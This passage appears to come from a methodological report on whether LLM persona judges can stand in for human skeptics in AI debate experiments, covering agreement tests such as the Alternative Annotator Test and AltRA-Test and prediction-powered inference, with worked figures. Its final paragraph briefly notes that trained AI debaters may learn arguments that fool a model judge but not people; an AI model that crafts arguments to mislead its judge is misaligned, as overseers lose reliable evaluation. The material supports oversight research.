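3. Measure how often two skeptics agree about the same debate, which is the standard for a substitute group member. If the aim is to copy one particular person, also ask some participants for their verdict on the same debate again a few weeks later.

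4. Report mainstream and skeptical judges separately. Averages can hide opposite effects, as Occhipinti and colleagues found when demographic personas helped some groups and hurt others.

5. Count changes of mind as well as final verdicts. The rule that repeats the first verdict does well on agreement but misses every reversal. Count corrections and new mistakes separately, and check whether people and persona judges made them in the same debates. A simulation could match both totals while changing its mind about entirely different claims.

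6. Repeat everything with the arguments in the opposite order, the claim in a negative form and the persona in different words. Run some personas twice with nothing changed, to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary randomness. If the conclusion depends on the wording, report the range of results instead of the best one.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a pass mark, which these checks lack. Under this test, a model can replace human annotators if it represents the group about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

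Suppose three skeptics and a persona judge each give verdicts on the same 100 debates. The experimenter sets one skeptic aside and counts, for each debate, how many of the other two agree with her and how many agree with the persona judge. Whichever has more agreement wins that debate, and equal agreement is a tie. If the skeptic wins 20 debates and the persona judge wins 16, with 64 ties, she leads by 4 percentage points.

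Calderon and colleagues allow the model to be slightly worse, because it is cheaper. The size of this allowance, ε (epsilon), depends on whom the model would replace: 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers. A paired t-test then checks whether the person's lead is reliably smaller than the allowance:

**t = (lead − ε) / (s / √n)**

Here n is the number of debates and s is the standard deviation of the results, with each of her wins counted as 1, each of the model's wins as −1 and each tie as 0. In the example, s is about 0.6. With an allowance of 0.1, t is −1.0, which isn't significant (p = 0.16), so the model fails against this skeptic. With an allowance of 0.2, t is −2.7 and the model passes (p = 0.005). The experimenter repeats the comparison for the other two skeptics and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes overall if it passes against at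 least half of the skeptics.

The result can depend on whether the laboratory treats its skeptics as crowd-workers or as experts on their own opinions, so it should set the allowance before seeing any verdicts.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including summary ratings and images of skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test when given the right prompt. None of the models had a persona. Passing on one kind of task was weak evidence that a model would pass on another, and a model could pass on one aspect of a summary's quality but fail on another.

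A more basic limitation is that a persona judge can pass the test by standing in for a typical member of its group, without reproducing the differences between members. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when there is a fixed set of possible answers, the ideal judge always gives the majority's answer. A simulated skeptic that always sided with most skeptics would therefore get a perfect score, but a hundred copies of it would never disagree with each other.

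It is also hard to run, because the same people have to judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The method draws three human answers for each item, replaces one at random with the model's answer, and compares agreement within the all-human panel and the mixed panel. It repeats this many times with different samples of items and answers. By default, the model passes if it reliably adds no more than 10 percent to the human disagreement. For example, if agreement among people is 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.70. The model may add up to 0.07, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.23.

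About 100 items are often enough. For 100 debates, thirty skeptics could judge ten each, giving every debate three verdicts. At 11 minutes a debate, this would take people about 55 hours in total. Rahman and colleagues' data isn't enough to run the test for each belief group, because each claim had fewer than two skeptical judges on average, and those judges each saw a different debate.

The allowance grows with human disagreement, so a model can pass too easily when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, so the third check in the list above has to come before this one.

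The test also has two versions for researchers who care about differences between people. In one, a model fails if it makes the panel agree too much, which would catch a simulated skeptic that always sides with the majority. The other runs the test separately within each group. On a set of chatbot safety ratings, four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but three of them failed among Latino raters.

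Omar and colleagues also tested models on a dataset of persuasiveness judgments, and the results are a bad sign for debate experiments. Human agreement was 0.31. Replacing one of the three human answers with a model's lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18, and none of the 11 models passed with the standard prompt. These models had no personas either, so a good persona might help, but judging which argument persuades people seems to be one of the harder tasks for a model.

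### Combining a few people with many simulations

Researchers can use real and simulated judges together. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) treats a model as if its answers came from a limited number of people. Collecting more simulated answers than that number makes a result look more precise without making it more accurate. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by using some human judgments to correct the simulated ones.

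Suppose the goal is to estimate how often skeptics reach the right verdict after a debate. Skeptics judge n debates, and persona judges judge those same debates along with a much larger set that no person has seen. The estimate is:

**estimate = human accuracy + λ × (simulated accuracy on the larger set − simulated accuracy on the n debates)**

The term in brackets measures how much easier or harder the n debates were for the simulated judges than the larger set. If the judges were right in 78 percent of the n debates but 80 percent of the larger set, the n debates were probably slightly harder than average, so the human figure should go up a little. The weight λ (lambda) sets the size of this adjustment.

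This estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the simulated judges are far more accurate than people, because their excess accuracy appears in both terms and cancels out. What matters is whether they succeed and fail on the same debates as people. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to comparisons of translation systems. They show that, with the best choice of λ and a very large simulated set, the share of human judgments saved is roughly the square of the correlation, r, between the human and simulated scores. In other words:

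**equivalent number of human judgments = n / (1 − r²)**

Nobody has published this figure for persona judges, but the percentages from the COVID-19 debates are enough to calculate it. With rounded figures, people were right 70 percent of the time, persona judges were right 78 percent of the time, and the two agreed in 66 percent of debates. Both were therefore right in 57 percent of debates:

**(0.66 + 0.70 + 0.78 − 1) / 2 = 0.57**

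If their successes were unrelated, both would be right in 54.6 percent (0.70 × 0.78). The difference, 0.024, is the covariance, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

**r = 0.024 / √(0.70 × 0.30 × 0.78 × 0.22) ≈ 0.13**

Combining 200 human verdicts with an unlimited supply of simulated ones gives as much information as about 203 human verdicts alone. People would need about 37 hours to give the 200 verdicts, and the simulations would save them roughly 36 minutes of further judging. Adding the simulated verdicts would shrink the margin of error from 6.35 percentage points to 6.30.

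The table gives the same calculation for other sources of information. The figures for the default judge and for people's first verdicts also come from Rahman and colleagues' percentages, and the last three rows are hypothetical.

| Source combined with 200 human verdicts | Correlation | Equivalent human verdicts | Human verdicts needed to match 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona judge | 0.13 | 203 | 197 |
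| Default judge | 0.24 | 212 | 189 |
| People's own first verdicts | 0.43 | 244 | 164 |
| Better simulation | 0.50 | 267 | 150 |
| Much better simulation | 0.70 | 392 | 102 |
| Near-perfect simulation | 0.90 | 1,053 | 38 |

The gain grows slowly at first because it depends on the square of the correlation. At the accuracies above, a correlation of 0.5 would require the persona judge to agree with people in about 80 percent of debates. If better personas raised agreement by ten points, to 76 percent, without changing either accuracy, the correlation would be about 0.39, and 200 human verdicts would be worth about 236. Ten points is roughly the largest improvement He and colleagues reported, though on a different task.

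People's verdicts before they read the arguments would be more useful than either kind of model judge, though collecting them takes time. A laboratory could ask many people whether each claim is true, which is much quicker than judging a debate, and have only some of them go on to read the arguments.

The accuracy and agreement figures for the persona and default judges seem to come from different runs, so the true correlations could be somewhat higher or lower. The calculation also assumes the best value of λ, which is about 0.14 for the persona judge. Giving the simulated verdicts full weight (λ = 1) would make the estimate less precise, as if there were only about 126 human verdicts instead of 200.

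In practice, the experimenter has to estimate λ from the same 200 debates, and the error in that estimate could cancel the gain when the correlation is as weak as 0.13. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement when it combined human preferences with weakly correlated model preferences. It found a better result when it used the model only for comparisons where the model was likely to agree with people. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many human labels a study needs. When the model's predictions carry no information, the formulas give the same number as for a study without a model.

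The method can also estimate the difference between two protocols, such as debate and consultancy, if people and simulated judges assess the same claims under both. Its usefulness then depends on how strongly debate's benefit to people on each claim correlates with its benefit to the simulated judges. Even a negative correlation would be useful, because the method uses the square of the correlation. A persona judge that reliably became less accurate on exactly the claims where people became more accurate would save human effort, although it would simulate people poorly. Reacting in the opposite direction only on average, as Claude's erroneous judges did, isn't enough, because the reactions would have to be opposite claim by claim.

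The human verdicts also have to come from a random sample of the cases the laboratory wants to learn about. Verdicts from mainstream judges can't correct simulated skeptics. Verdicts collected before the debaters were trained also can't correct simulations run after training, because the debaters may have learned arguments that fool the model but not people.
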